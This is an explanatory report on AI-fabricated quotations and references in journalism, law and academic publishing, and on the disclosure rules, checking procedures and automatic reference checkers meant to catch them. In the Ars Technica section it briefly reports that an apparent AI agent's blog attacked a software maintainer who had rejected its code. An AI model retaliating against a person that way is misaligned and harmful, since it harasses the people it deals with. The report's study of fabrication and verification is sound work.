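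How much trust a writer loses by disclosing AI use may depend on what the disclosure contains. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment on news articles in which a detailed account of AI use lowered readers' trust but a one-line notice did not. Readers still said they preferred the detailed version, or a short one they could expand. A newspaper that wants to protect its reputation therefore has a reason to publish the one-line notice, even though it is the least useful to anyone deciding what to check. One exception to the loss of trust is the experiment reported in *LLM or Human?*. As Mohapatra and Pruthi describe it, disclosure increased readers' trust in research summaries, and without it readers speculated about who had written them.

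All these experiments measured trust, not whether readers opened the sources. A reader who trusts the writer less might look up the citations, or might discount the true ones along with the false. In the Boston University experiment, students checked more after a warning about inaccurate summaries but not after one about mathematics. This suggests that a warning has to mention the relevant weakness, and a disclosure such as "We used AI to polish the language" doesn't mention references.

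The Federal Court promises that judges won't draw an adverse inference from a declaration, but this doesn't bind clients, who may ask what they were paying for, or opponents. Crampton hopes that a declaration will lead the other side to examine each citation much more carefully. That scrutiny does little harm to a lawyer who has read every case, but it gives one who hasn't a strong reason not to declare. Documents with declarations could then be safer than those without, in which case a clerk who concentrated on the declared ones would be checking the wrong documents.

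### The best case for disclosure

Supporters can reply that AI use is a useful warning sign if people know about it. Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as fully AI-generated and 100 it had labelled as human-written. They found errors in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. About 5% of the articles in the study had the fully AI-generated label. If partly AI-written articles are as accurate as human ones, an editor who checked only that 5% would catch about 31% of the articles that contained errors. This is the best evidence for any of the three aims, and it supports directing reviewers to risky documents. But most of the errors were wrong facts rather than false sources. The labels also came from a detector, and an editor who relied on disclosures instead would have seen very few of these articles, perhaps only the weather reports.

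Disclosure can also help expose misrepresented cases, which Ontario's certificate does not cover. Under the Federal Court's rule, the lawyer in *RSR Road Surface Recycling*, who had not read the cases he cited, would have had to declare the AI-generated content, which would have given his opponent a reason to read the cases. If a declaration lists the paragraphs with AI-generated content, the opponent also knows where to start. The duty to disclose also applies to people without lawyers, who have no professional obligations to the court.

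These are good reasons to want the information, but not necessarily to make it public. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep notes of their AI use and that newspapers ask outside contributors about it when they submit an article. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose adding a field to the submission form for the uses of AI that matter most, so that reviewers can see them. An editor who learns about AI use before publication can still correct the sources, and the writer may have less to fear from an editor than from the public. The form should ask whether AI found, summarised or formatted any of the sources.

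None of this research links disclosure to fewer false sources. Neither He and Bu nor Mohapatra and Pruthi checked references. Canadian totals don't show a link either. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, reports that decisions flagging fictitious citations rose from at least 111 in March 2026 to 186 in early July. But 167 of the 249 courts and tribunals had no AI policy, and the total does not separate those that require disclosure from the rest. Almost nobody made a declaration in the Federal Court, so its experience doesn't show that declarations are useless when people do make them.

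ICLR's papers and disclosure statements are public, so a researcher could test whether disclosure reduces false references by running a reference checker on the 12,577 submissions with a statement and the roughly 7,000 without one. A lower error rate in the first group might only mean that careful authors are more likely to disclose. A better test would be to randomly select half the authors at the next conference and ask them, before they upload their papers, to list every reference that an AI found or formatted. If being asked prompts authors to check their references, their papers should contain fewer false ones than the other half's.

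## Tracing quotations to recordings and documents in newsrooms

Readers can rarely check a newspaper's quotations, even if they take an AI disclosure seriously. A judge can look up a case because lawyers cite published decisions by volume and page. But much of a reporter's evidence comes from interviews, which may exist only as an audio file or a page of shorthand, and the article doesn't say where in the recording or notes the quoted words appear. Often only the reporter and the person quoted can tell whether a quotation is right.

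Some magazines employ fact-checkers, who go back to the recordings or call the sources. Most daily newspapers and news sites don't, and their editors generally work from the reporter's text. Even outlets with fact-checkers sometimes skip this check. In May 2025, Wired published a story by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelancer. The magazine later said the story was an AI fabrication and had not been properly fact-checked, according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026).

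Ordinary editing doesn't replace tracing quotations to their sources, because an editor can improve the text around a quotation without seeing where it came from. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up.

In three cases from the first half of 2026, reporters or their employers explained how a false quotation got into print. The supposed sources were all public (a blog post, a speech and a magazine issue), so outsiders could check them. A false quotation from a private phone call is much harder to expose, so false quotations are probably more common than the known cases suggest.

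### Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular charting software. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. He described the episode on his own blog, which the Ars article quoted.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, later explained the error in a statement that Tobitt quotes. He was ill and was adding material from Shambaugh's post to an existing draft. He tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word for his outline. The tool did not process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes, mistook it for quotations and put it in the draft without checking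 it against the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives an example that does not appear in Shambaugh's post, a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

Once the words were in the notes in quotation marks, nothing in the draft showed that they had come from ChatGPT. The post was public and fairly short, so an editor could have searched it for each quotation in a minute or two. *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* raises the question of whether the site had any process for confirming quotations.

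Shambaugh, whom Ars had not contacted before publication, found the error himself. The site removed the article the same day. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published that Sunday, says that the site allows AI-generated material only when it is labeled and used for demonstration, and that a review of recent work had found no other problems. The note doesn't explain how the quotations got into the story. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that the site had fired Edwards by the end of February.

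Edwards broke a rule about what the site published, but he didn't know he was publishing AI-generated material, so the rule gave him no reason to stop. Ars has since adopted a rule about the step where he went wrong. Tobitt quotes its ban on using AI to "generate, extract, or summarise material that is then attributed to a named source". The ban covers paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views as well as quotations. It would have prohibited Edwards's first tool even if it had worked perfectly.

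### The New York Times

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published an article by its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, about Prime Minister Mark Carney's new majority. It quoted a March speech in which the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, had supposedly said that members of his party who had joined Carney's Liberals should resign and run in by-elections if "these turncoats have any shred of integrity left". *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quotation also ran in print, on page A7.

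The fullest account is *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), published in the Canadian magazine The Walrus. A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool supplied links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it. The published remark was an AI summary of what he had said. The reporter had links to the video but evidently did not check the quotation against it.

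A reader called Iris searched Poilievre's March speeches, could not find the remark and asked Stevis-Gridneff about it on the social network Bluesky on 15 April. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. Its spokesperson said the delay occurred because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

The article now quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. According to the editors' note reproduced in Willison (2026), he did not call such members turncoats in that speech. The false quotation was harsher, was attributed to the wrong month and proposed a different remedy. Even without quotation marks, the article would have misrepresented the speech.

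Under the Times's policy, as Cyca quotes it, any use of generative AI "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists", and editors must review the result. A reporter searching for remarks she has not yet seen is hardly beginning with vetted information. But the paper's guidelines from early 2025 also suggested that staff use AI for research, according to Nieman Lab, so she could reasonably have thought the search was allowed. A week before the reporter's article appeared, the newsroom's union had called the paper's AI standards too vague, according to Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026). The union was negotiating a contract at the time, which gave it its own reasons to press the criticism.

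The editors' note says that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". It doesn't mention the editors who were supposed to review the article. The spokesperson would not tell Cyca which tool the reporter had used, or whether AI-generated text may appear in articles if somebody checks it. On 12 May the paper sent a reminder of its AI rules to freelancers, although the reporter was on staff. The Times said it sends such guidance regularly.

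### Peter Vandermeersch

Peter Vandermeersch is a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and head of the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. He later became the group's fellow for journalism and society, and wrote a Substack newsletter about the news business. He had ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini summarise reports, then wrote posts from the summaries.

One of Vandermeersch's posts covered a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) and quoted eight commentators. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that none of the eight appears in the issue. Its author was one of the eight and could not find the supposed remark anywhere else. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, checked all 53 posts and found fabricated or unverifiable quotations in 15. NRC published the findings, and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from his fellowship.

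Neither CJR nor Tobitt names a company rule that the writer broke. He was writing on his own blog, probably without an editor, so the false quotations could go straight from the summary to readers. He had already noticed AI-generated quotations in two articles late in 2025 but did not correct them.

Vandermeersch wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR replied that nobody had said anything he could have paraphrased. His remedy would have hidden the problem, because a paraphrase gives readers no exact words to search for. A lawyer hides a similar problem by deleting an invented case from a brief but keeping the statement of law. A newsroom that bans AI-generated quotations but lets reporters paraphrase from AI summaries can expect fewer false quotations but more misrepresented sources. The new Ars rule avoids this by covering both quotations and paraphrases.

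### What newsroom rules cover

Most of the newspapers that Russell and colleagues sampled had no public AI policy, and the absence of one can matter, as a case at the Wisconsin State Journal suggests. In July 2025 it ran a front-page story with an invented source and invented quotations, then fired the reporter, Audrey Korte, for unauthorised use of AI. The paper's owner had installed the AI program on her work computer, and Korte said she had received neither training nor a written policy, according to Shreiner, in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*

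The Times has different rules for freelancers and staff. Freelancers may not use AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase your writing", as Harrison Dupré reports in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*. The ban also covers AI search products such as Google's AI Overviews. The Times still allows "high-level brainstorming", according to the reminder it sent in May, which is reproduced in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* (Pugliese).

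The New York Times gives its staff approved AI tools but, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*, bars them from using AI to draft or significantly revise an article. Since November 2026, a single internal program, News Agent, has provided archive search, stylebook checks and document analysis, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*. More than 100 of the paper's journalists had already entered about 4,500 questions into an earlier tool for searching the Epstein files.

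The Times has good reasons to treat freelancers differently. It can test the tools it gives its staff and train people to use them, and outside writers seem to use AI more. Russell and colleagues' detector flagged 4.5% of opinion articles in the Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, many of them by guest contributors, but only 0.7% of the papers' news articles. Still, the Poilievre error came from a staff member's research, which the stricter rules for freelancers don't cover.

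A ban is also hard to enforce. In November 2026 the same detector classed more than 70% of a Times opinion essay as AI-generated. The contributor denied using AI and said the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with editors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* Editors can't tell from the text alone whether a writer used AI, but they can check a quotation without knowing that.

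Suppose that a reporter asks an AI tool for a politician's latest remarks and gets back a set of quotations. The rules treat this differently:

| Rule | What it controls | Effect on the reporter's search |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, before the error | AI-generated material in published articles | Allows the search, but not publication of invented words |
| Ars Technica, now | AI-supplied material attributed to a named source | Forbids using the returned words, even as a paraphrase |
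| New York Times, freelancers | Nearly all uses of AI | Forbids the search |
| New York Times, staff | Drafting and major revision | Apparently allows the search, but the reporter must check the result |

International agencies and broadcasters focus more on approving tools. In CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), Jane Barrett of Reuters describes a committee, chaired by the editor-in-chief, that meets monthly to test AI tools against the agency's standards before approving them. The committee can also shut a tool down, and everyone must take annual refresher training. Sashka Koloff, standards editor at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, says the broadcaster uses AI tools under editorial oversight and constantly reviews its policies. At Bloomberg News, every journalist is responsible for every word they publish.

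None of the editors in that article describes a step for checking quotations against recordings. They were talking about AI policy, so the step may exist elsewhere in their procedures. But approving a tool does little to stop a reporter from trusting its output, which was the problem at the Times. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish publisher Zetland, says of its written policy, "I doubt anyone ever looks at it," and relies on newsroom culture instead.

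Rules that call for human review can also be too vague to help. The Danish newspaper Berlingske lets reporters use AI for research and summaries if a journalist processes the output. In May 2026 it suspended a journalist over an article with fabricated quotations and experts. Tobitt reports that the journalist wanted an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received that article and made up the results. Checking the output against the earlier article would have revealed the fabrications.

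### What audits and corrections show

Newsrooms have published very little data for testing these rules. Ars Technica doesn't say how many articles it reviewed or whether anyone compared their quotations with the sources. Tobitt's list, like Charlotin's database of court cases, covers only failures that became known.

The clearest audit is an old one by the technology site CNET, which began publishing short financial explainers drafted by AI in late 2022. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After readers found errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41. Only a small number needed substantial correction, and the examples CNET gave were transposed numbers and incomplete company names, not false quotations. Today's models are far better. But human editors had reviewed every article before it was published, which suggests that editing a draft is a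 poor way to find its errors.

Russell and colleagues' detector flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. They suggest that large papers have stricter editorial rules, but such papers also have more reporters and less need for automation. The figures also don't measure anything about quotations.

Axios has been testing its editing assistant as a fact-checker, but the software can't yet take over the job. Eileen O'Reilly, Axios's head of standards, told CJR that the tool misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong, though she thinks it is getting much closer.

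### How to check a quotation

Suppose that a reporter has interviewed a city engineer, the fictional Maria Stone, about a damaged bridge. An AI summary of the recording includes the quotation "We should have closed the bridge in March." A full check has five steps:

1. **Find the original.** The reporter opens the recording, not the summary or the transcript, and finds the words at 31 minutes and 40 seconds. An automatic transcript can help her find the place. Cyca uses transcripts this way and then transcribes the passage herself.
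2. **Compare the words.** She plays the passage and compares it with the draft one word at a time. They match.
3. **Listen to what surrounds them.** Just before the quotation Stone says "People keep telling me", and just after it, "They're wrong." The words are accurate, but the quotation reverses her view. The reporter also confirms who is speaking. At the Sacramento Bee, an editor had to change an AI-assisted article after publication because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement, according to CJR.
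4. **Log the location.** She writes down the file and the time, or the document and the page.
5. **Let an editor sample the log.** The editor picks some entries and opens the original at each one.

The log for the bridge story might look like this:

| Words in the draft | Location | What the reporter heard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should have closed the bridge in March." | Stone interview, 4 May, 31:40 | The same words, but Stone is repeating her critics | Delete, or report that she disagrees |
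| "Nobody showed me the report." | Stone interview, 4 May, 12:05 | The same words, about the 2023 inspection | Keep, and give the year |
| "Safety has to come first." | None | Nothing like it on the recording | Delete |

Without the third step, the check would pass the first quotation, which is real but misleading. That step takes the most judgement, and a reporter on deadline will probably skip it first.

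When an interview has no recording, the reporter can log the page of her notebook and, if the wording matters, call the source back to confirm it. For a confidential source, the log can use a code, and only one senior editor needs access to the original. Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor whom Shreiner interviewed, warns that uploading an interview to a transcription service may put such a source at risk.

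If tracing each quotation takes two minutes, which is only a guess, an article with eight quotations needs about 15 minutes. It takes less if the reporter writes down the recording's timestamp when she first copies the words into her notes. Ars Technica could also have caught its error at that step.

Checking a random sample of articles is much more likely to catch a writer who repeatedly uses false quotations than an isolated mistake. An editor who had checked every quotation in five of Vandermeersch's 53 posts, chosen at random, would have had an 83% chance of picking at least one of the 15 that contained false quotations. If only one article in a hundred contains a false quotation, an editor who checks five has a 5% chance of finding it. Reporters therefore have to log every quotation before publication, and the editor's sample mainly shows whether she can rely on their logs.

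### Asking where instead of whether

Asking the reporter whether she has verified the quotations, as many editors would, is a weaker check, because her answer depends on what she believes and what she counts as verifying. Vandermeersch says he trusted his summaries to be accurate. Edwards had set out to collect verbatim passages and had what looked like a list of them. A reporter in either position could say yes without lying, especially since people tend to accept a machine's output.

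A reporter who has to say where a quotation appears must first find it. Edwards would have searched Shambaugh's blog post and not found the quoted words. Vandermeersch would have had to name a page in an issue where none of his eight commentators appeared. At the Times, the reporter already had a link to the video of the speech, so the editor would have had to insist on the minute and second of the quoted words.

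A location is also much easier for someone else to check than a "yes". The editor can go to 31:40 and listen for twenty seconds instead of searching the whole interview. A reporter can still copy a time from an AI transcript without listening, and the time may be right even if the words are wrong. But this is riskier for the reporter than just saying yes, because the editor may check that entry.

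Dishonest contributors are a harder problem. When the editors of The Grind, a Toronto magazine, challenged several freelancers in 2025 about articles that seemed AI-written, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for the people they had supposedly interviewed, according to Tobitt. An editor who doesn't know a writer should ask for the recording itself, or reach the source through a number she found herself. An editor at The Local, another Toronto publication, came to doubt a freelancer and contacted people quoted in her earlier articles, who told him they had never spoken to her.

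## Automatic reference checks before a paper or brief is accepted

A program can look up most of the sources in reference lists and case citations because they are published works. A conference, journal or court can run the program before accepting a document, while the author can still correct mistakes. Most checkers test only whether a source exists and whether the reference describes it accurately, so a real source that doesn't support the text still passes.

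### How a checker works

RefChecker (Russinovich), the program behind one of the NeurIPS scans, and CiteAudit (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Notre Dame, work in similar ways.

The program first splits the reference list into entries, then splits each entry into a title, authors, venue, year and any identifier, such as a DOI. RefChecker can read an author's source files as well as PDFs. Russinovich recommends using a language model for complicated reference lists but warns that GPT-4o may make up DOIs, so a checker can add a false detail to a genuine reference.

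RefChecker then looks for a matching record in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref and two other catalogues. It lets small differences pass, such as a year that is off by one, but marks a reference as suspicious if:

- no catalogue lists the work
- fewer than 60% of the cited authors match (for references with at least three authors)
- the DOI or arXiv number belongs to another paper
- the link is broken or leads to something else.

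A language model searches the web for each suspicious reference and rates it as likely, uncertain or unlikely to be fabricated. CiteAudit instead starts with references it has already verified, then searches the open web, and checks Google Scholar and publishers' records only if the reference remains in doubt. If the title, authors or other details still don't match, it labels the reference fake, even if the work exists.

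In the last step, a person opens the records for any reference the program could not clear, because some of the errors it reports are minor. In Russinovich's sample run, RefChecker reported 55 errors in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper behind today's language models. One was a first author cited as "Minh-Thang Luong" whom the catalogue lists as "Thang Luong". Another was a DOI ending in 91 instead of 90. No chatbot was involved in either error, and neither would stop a reader from finding the cited paper.

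### How often checkers are wrong

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit and several competing systems on 467 false and 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts. They also ran a cleaner test, with 3,586 genuine references from official bibliographic records.

| Tool | False references caught | Genuine references flagged | Genuine references flagged in the cleaner test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 4% |
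| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 17% |

CiteAudit did best, but its own developers ran the comparison. The table is also poor evidence about which of the other systems is better, because the differences between their results on the two tests are hard to believe. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in one test and nearly half in the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse on the clean records than on the messy ones. Shi and colleagues noticed that commercial chatbots did not reliably search the web even when told to, which may explain part of these differences.

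CiteAudit's own figures have changed too. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* cited an earlier version of the paper, in which CiteAudit caught all 467 false references and flagged 100 genuine ones. In the current version, it catches 444 false references and flags 149 genuine ones. The developers have since switched the model that makes the final judgement, so the two versions may describe different systems.

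At a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest paper with 50 references would get two or three false flags on average, and would have a 93% chance of getting at least one if the errors are independent. In the test, about one reference in seven was false, so three quarters of CiteAudit's flags were right. Russinovich and colleagues find that the share of false references in conference proceedings is usually below 1%. At 1%, CiteAudit would raise more than five false alarms for every false reference it caught.

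Developers can reduce false alarms by making a checker more selective about what it flags. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 91% of the references that the Lancet audit's program flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated. The program passed each flag through a series of filters, but it skipped every reference without a standard identifier.

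Some errors arise before the search starts. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* classed 939 citations in AI survey papers as phantoms. When its author, İlter, checked the papers' source files, he found that none of the 939 was fabricated. Many of the PDFs had lost the spaces between words, so his program had joined DOIs to the text after them and looked up identifiers that didn't exist. It had also mistaken fragments of tables for references. The program had extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

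Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter found mixed details of real works with invented ones, which makes them hard for any checker to catch. One cited the paper on Self-Refine, a method for getting models to improve their own answers, with the correct arXiv number but an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only looked up the number would have confirmed it. Comparing authors helps only if the search finds the real work, and in five of the nine cases searching for the altered title did not find it. İlter's automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine.

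He recommends that checkers separate "not found" from "not checked", because a search that failed for technical reasons provides no evidence about the reference. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes CiteTracer, a checker with a middle category for references it can't resolve. It sorted 97.55% of 2,450 citations correctly into its three categories, but its developers had made the false ones by altering real references, and the citations were supplied as tidy BibTeX entries. Publishers receive messier references. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that references come in many formats, often lack DOIs, and can cause errors in simple tools.

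### A test on legal briefs

Fewer programs check legal citations, and the free databases they depend on have gaps. To test how well AI models find citation errors, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a collection of 1,300 short passages. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and half of these contain planted errors. Language models wrote the other 300, which state what a case decided and are mostly wrong. The tested models could search CourtListener and the web before listing the errors.

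Recall is the share of errors that a model finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A model that flagged every citation would have perfect recall but poor precision. Liu and colleagues reported in a blog post that GPT-5's recall was 82.8%, and the paper has later figures, including some for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Recall by type of error | GPT-5, blog post | GPT-5, paper | Claude Opus 4.8, paper |
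|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case-name mismatch | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page reference | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues made sure the planted citations were false by using law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A fake citation from a chatbot usually names a real series, which makes it more plausible.

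The 84.0% for misrepresented content matters more, because it suggests that a program can catch errors that existence checks miss. But about three fifths of those errors come from the 300 model-written statements, which older models produced when asked for a case's main ruling. Some of these may be easier to spot than a lawyer's slight exaggeration of a case that nearly fits.

The models struggle to catch wrong page references, largely because free databases often leave out the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. In one passage, GPT-5 had to check two phrases quoted from pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. It found the opinion and both phrases, but the free copy had no page markers, so it couldn't confirm the pages. In the blog post, Liu and colleagues blame missing information rather than the model, but how persistently a model searches for another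 copy also seems to matter. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5's own score later rose from 18.2% to 52.8%, and only about a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved lacked page numbers or usable text.

GPT-5's precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. One cause was that CourtListener did not list 132 of the test's genuine citations under the number given. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged two thirds. Opus 4.8 had a much higher precision, 76.1%, but missed more than a third of all errors. A court clerk would have to choose between a tool that wastes time on false alarms and one that misses more errors. Precision would probably be lower still on ordinary briefs, because most contain fewer errors than these passages.

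Full briefs are also much longer than these passages. A typical passage had two citations, yet GPT-5 used up its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the passages. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and both models have successors that may do better, although no model can read a page number that its database doesn't contain. In the most encouraging result, which was unplanned, GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659".

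### What conferences and arXiv do

The largest known use of a checker to reject papers was at ACL 2026. In its final checks of papers it had already accepted, the conference found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. ACL says that a program flagged possible problems and that senior organisers then reviewed every flagged citation to confirm that the work did not exist. The organisers rejected all the affected papers, acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's leadership later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so authors can't keep their place by correcting their references.

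ACL's rule applies whether a person or a model made up the reference, so the organisers don't have to argue about who used AI. But they ran the program only at the end, when the authors no longer had to stay anonymous. By then reviewers had spent months on papers that the conference would not publish. A check at submission would have saved much of that work.

ICLR rejects papers with hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics. For the 2026 conference, it used AI-text detectors to choose which papers its area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, should examine. Because these detectors make mistakes, ICLR acts only if a chair finds concrete evidence, such as a false reference. ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions, but in a test by Shi and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 47% of genuine references. If it does the same with ICLR submissions, the chairs will have many false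 alarms to check.

NeurIPS's position is less settled. The Decoder reports that both NeurIPS and ICLR consider hallucinated citations grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper. Yet after GPTZero listed false references in the 2025 papers, the NeurIPS board said the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". In its 2026 guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS makes authors fully responsible for their references and requires them to verify citations. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows rejection without review, but the offences it puts first are collusion and fake identities, not false references.

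arXiv has the toughest penalty, because it applies to the authors as well as the paper. They risk a one-year suspension if moderators find "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", as arXiv's scientific director put it to CERN Courier (2026). The evidence can be a citation to a non-existent paper or a leftover note from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East adds that another venue must accept the authors' later papers before arXiv will post them.

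Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of running RefChecker on one conference's papers at about four cents per paper, or $40 for 1,000. The larger expense is paying people to check the flagged references. At CiteAudit's false-alarm rate, 1,000 papers with 50 genuine references each would produce about 2,600 false flags. If each took two minutes to clear, which is only a guess, clearing them all would take 86 hours.

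### What a false reference proves

The case for severe penalties rests on the purpose of references, which is to support authors' claims and, as Fortune (2026) puts it, to demonstrate that they have actually read the work they cite. In the statistics blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica argues that conferences should treat a hallucinated reference like a hallucinated experimental result, even if the error was an accident and the rest of the paper is sound. She reasons that machine-learning researchers know models invent references, so those who leave no time to check have shown that getting the facts right is not a priority. She thinks the NeurIPS board's reply will tempt others to take the same risk.

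The opposite view is that a false reference may be little more than a typing error. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis quotes a colleague who believes such references "do not substantively change the conclusions of the work". A proof remains valid even if its bibliography contains an invented paper, and many references are there only because readers expect a long list.

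An example in Jessica's own post counts against the claim that a false reference proves the authors didn't read their sources. A friend of hers had a full set of correct citations and, just before a deadline, asked a model to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that didn't exist and listed the friend as one of its authors, alongside renowned researchers. The friend may well have read every work on the original list. The false reference in the Latham & Watkins filing arose in much the same way.

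A false reference proves that nobody compared the final list with the sources. A venue can reasonably reject a paper for that failure, but it is weaker grounds for a year's suspension. The number of false references is more informative. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, one of which had seven. Some invented co-authors appeared on more than one reference, which a formatting accident is unlikely to produce. Even so, he writes that the references can't establish how the errors arose.

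The checkers' error rates are a reason for careful procedure rather than mild penalties. ACL and ICLR both require a person to confirm a problem before they reject a paper. They should also let authors respond, because an obscure thesis or workshop paper can be missing from every catalogue, and an author who cited it can usually produce a copy. In İlter's audit, 19 of the 326 references that needed a closer look were real works that his catalogues had missed.

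### Filing a copy of every case

Courts could ask for copies of cited cases from the start, as Walter proposes in the National Law Review. Lawyers would save each case in an "authentication folder" as they read it, and the filing system would reject any brief whose table of authorities listed a case missing from the folder. Lawyers would then have to meet part of their Rule 11 duty before filing, rather than answer for it months later.

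Some courts already ask for links or copies, as in the Alberta appeal. Walter adds automatic refusal, which doesn't depend on a clerk or an opponent noticing that a copy is missing.

If the system also compared the copies with official texts, it would stop most invented cases and could catch a real citation number paired with the wrong case name. It would still miss wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresented cases.

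Walter responds to complaints about the burden by saying that lawyers must check their citations anyway and can get the cases without advanced research tools. Princeton data from Liu and colleagues cast some doubt on the second point. CourtListener could not find 2,854 of the 27,949 citations in the appeal briefs they collected, or about one in ten. Some of those cases may be there under another number, but others are available only from commercial services, which can charge up to $100 for a search. A large firm can easily afford that, but a tenant representing herself might have to drop a valid precedent because she can't pay to check it.

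The folder might be more useful afterwards, when a court could use a program to check the brief against it. If the copies have official page numbers, the program would not have to find each opinion, and two of GPT-5's main weaknesses in the LePhantomCite test would largely disappear. The program could search each copy for the quoted words, confirm the page and flag cases that don't seem to support the brief. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts try automatic screening at or before filing. Nobody has tested such screening with a folder of copies, but it would check for the errors that Walter's system would otherwise let through.

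### Replacing a flagged reference

The easiest way to deal with a false alarm is to show it to the author, who usually knows where the work is. But this also lets an author with a false reference replace it with a real one without reading the work.

Some checkers make that replacement easy. RefChecker generates a corrected entry for each error it finds, ready to paste into the reference list. This helps if the author read the work but miscopied its details, but not if the reference was invented. One fabricated reference in İlter's audit is to "ContrastiveMix", supposedly a 2024 paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix paper from that year, by Do, Lee and Hwang, is about searching for information across languages. If a checker suggested the real paper and the author accepted it, the reference would be accurate, but the sentence would cite a paper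 on a different subject.

One commenter on Jessica's post prefers an invented reference to an irrelevant one, because he finds out sooner that the invented one is useless. CiteAudit, subtitled "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", compares titles, authors and publication details. It can't detect whether the author read the source, so a correct reference to an unread paper will pass.

Nobody seems to have published before-and-after data on how often this happens. The ACL rejections offer a good opportunity to collect some. The organisers have the final versions of more than 100 papers with confirmed false references, and many will presumably come back with new reference lists. Researchers could find the replacements, mix them with references from the same papers that the program never flagged, and ask readers who don't know which is which whether each source supports the sentence that cites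 it. With about 100 references in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsupported citations from 10% to 25%. They should also count the authors who deleted the sentence or changed the claim, since those authors responded to the check properly.

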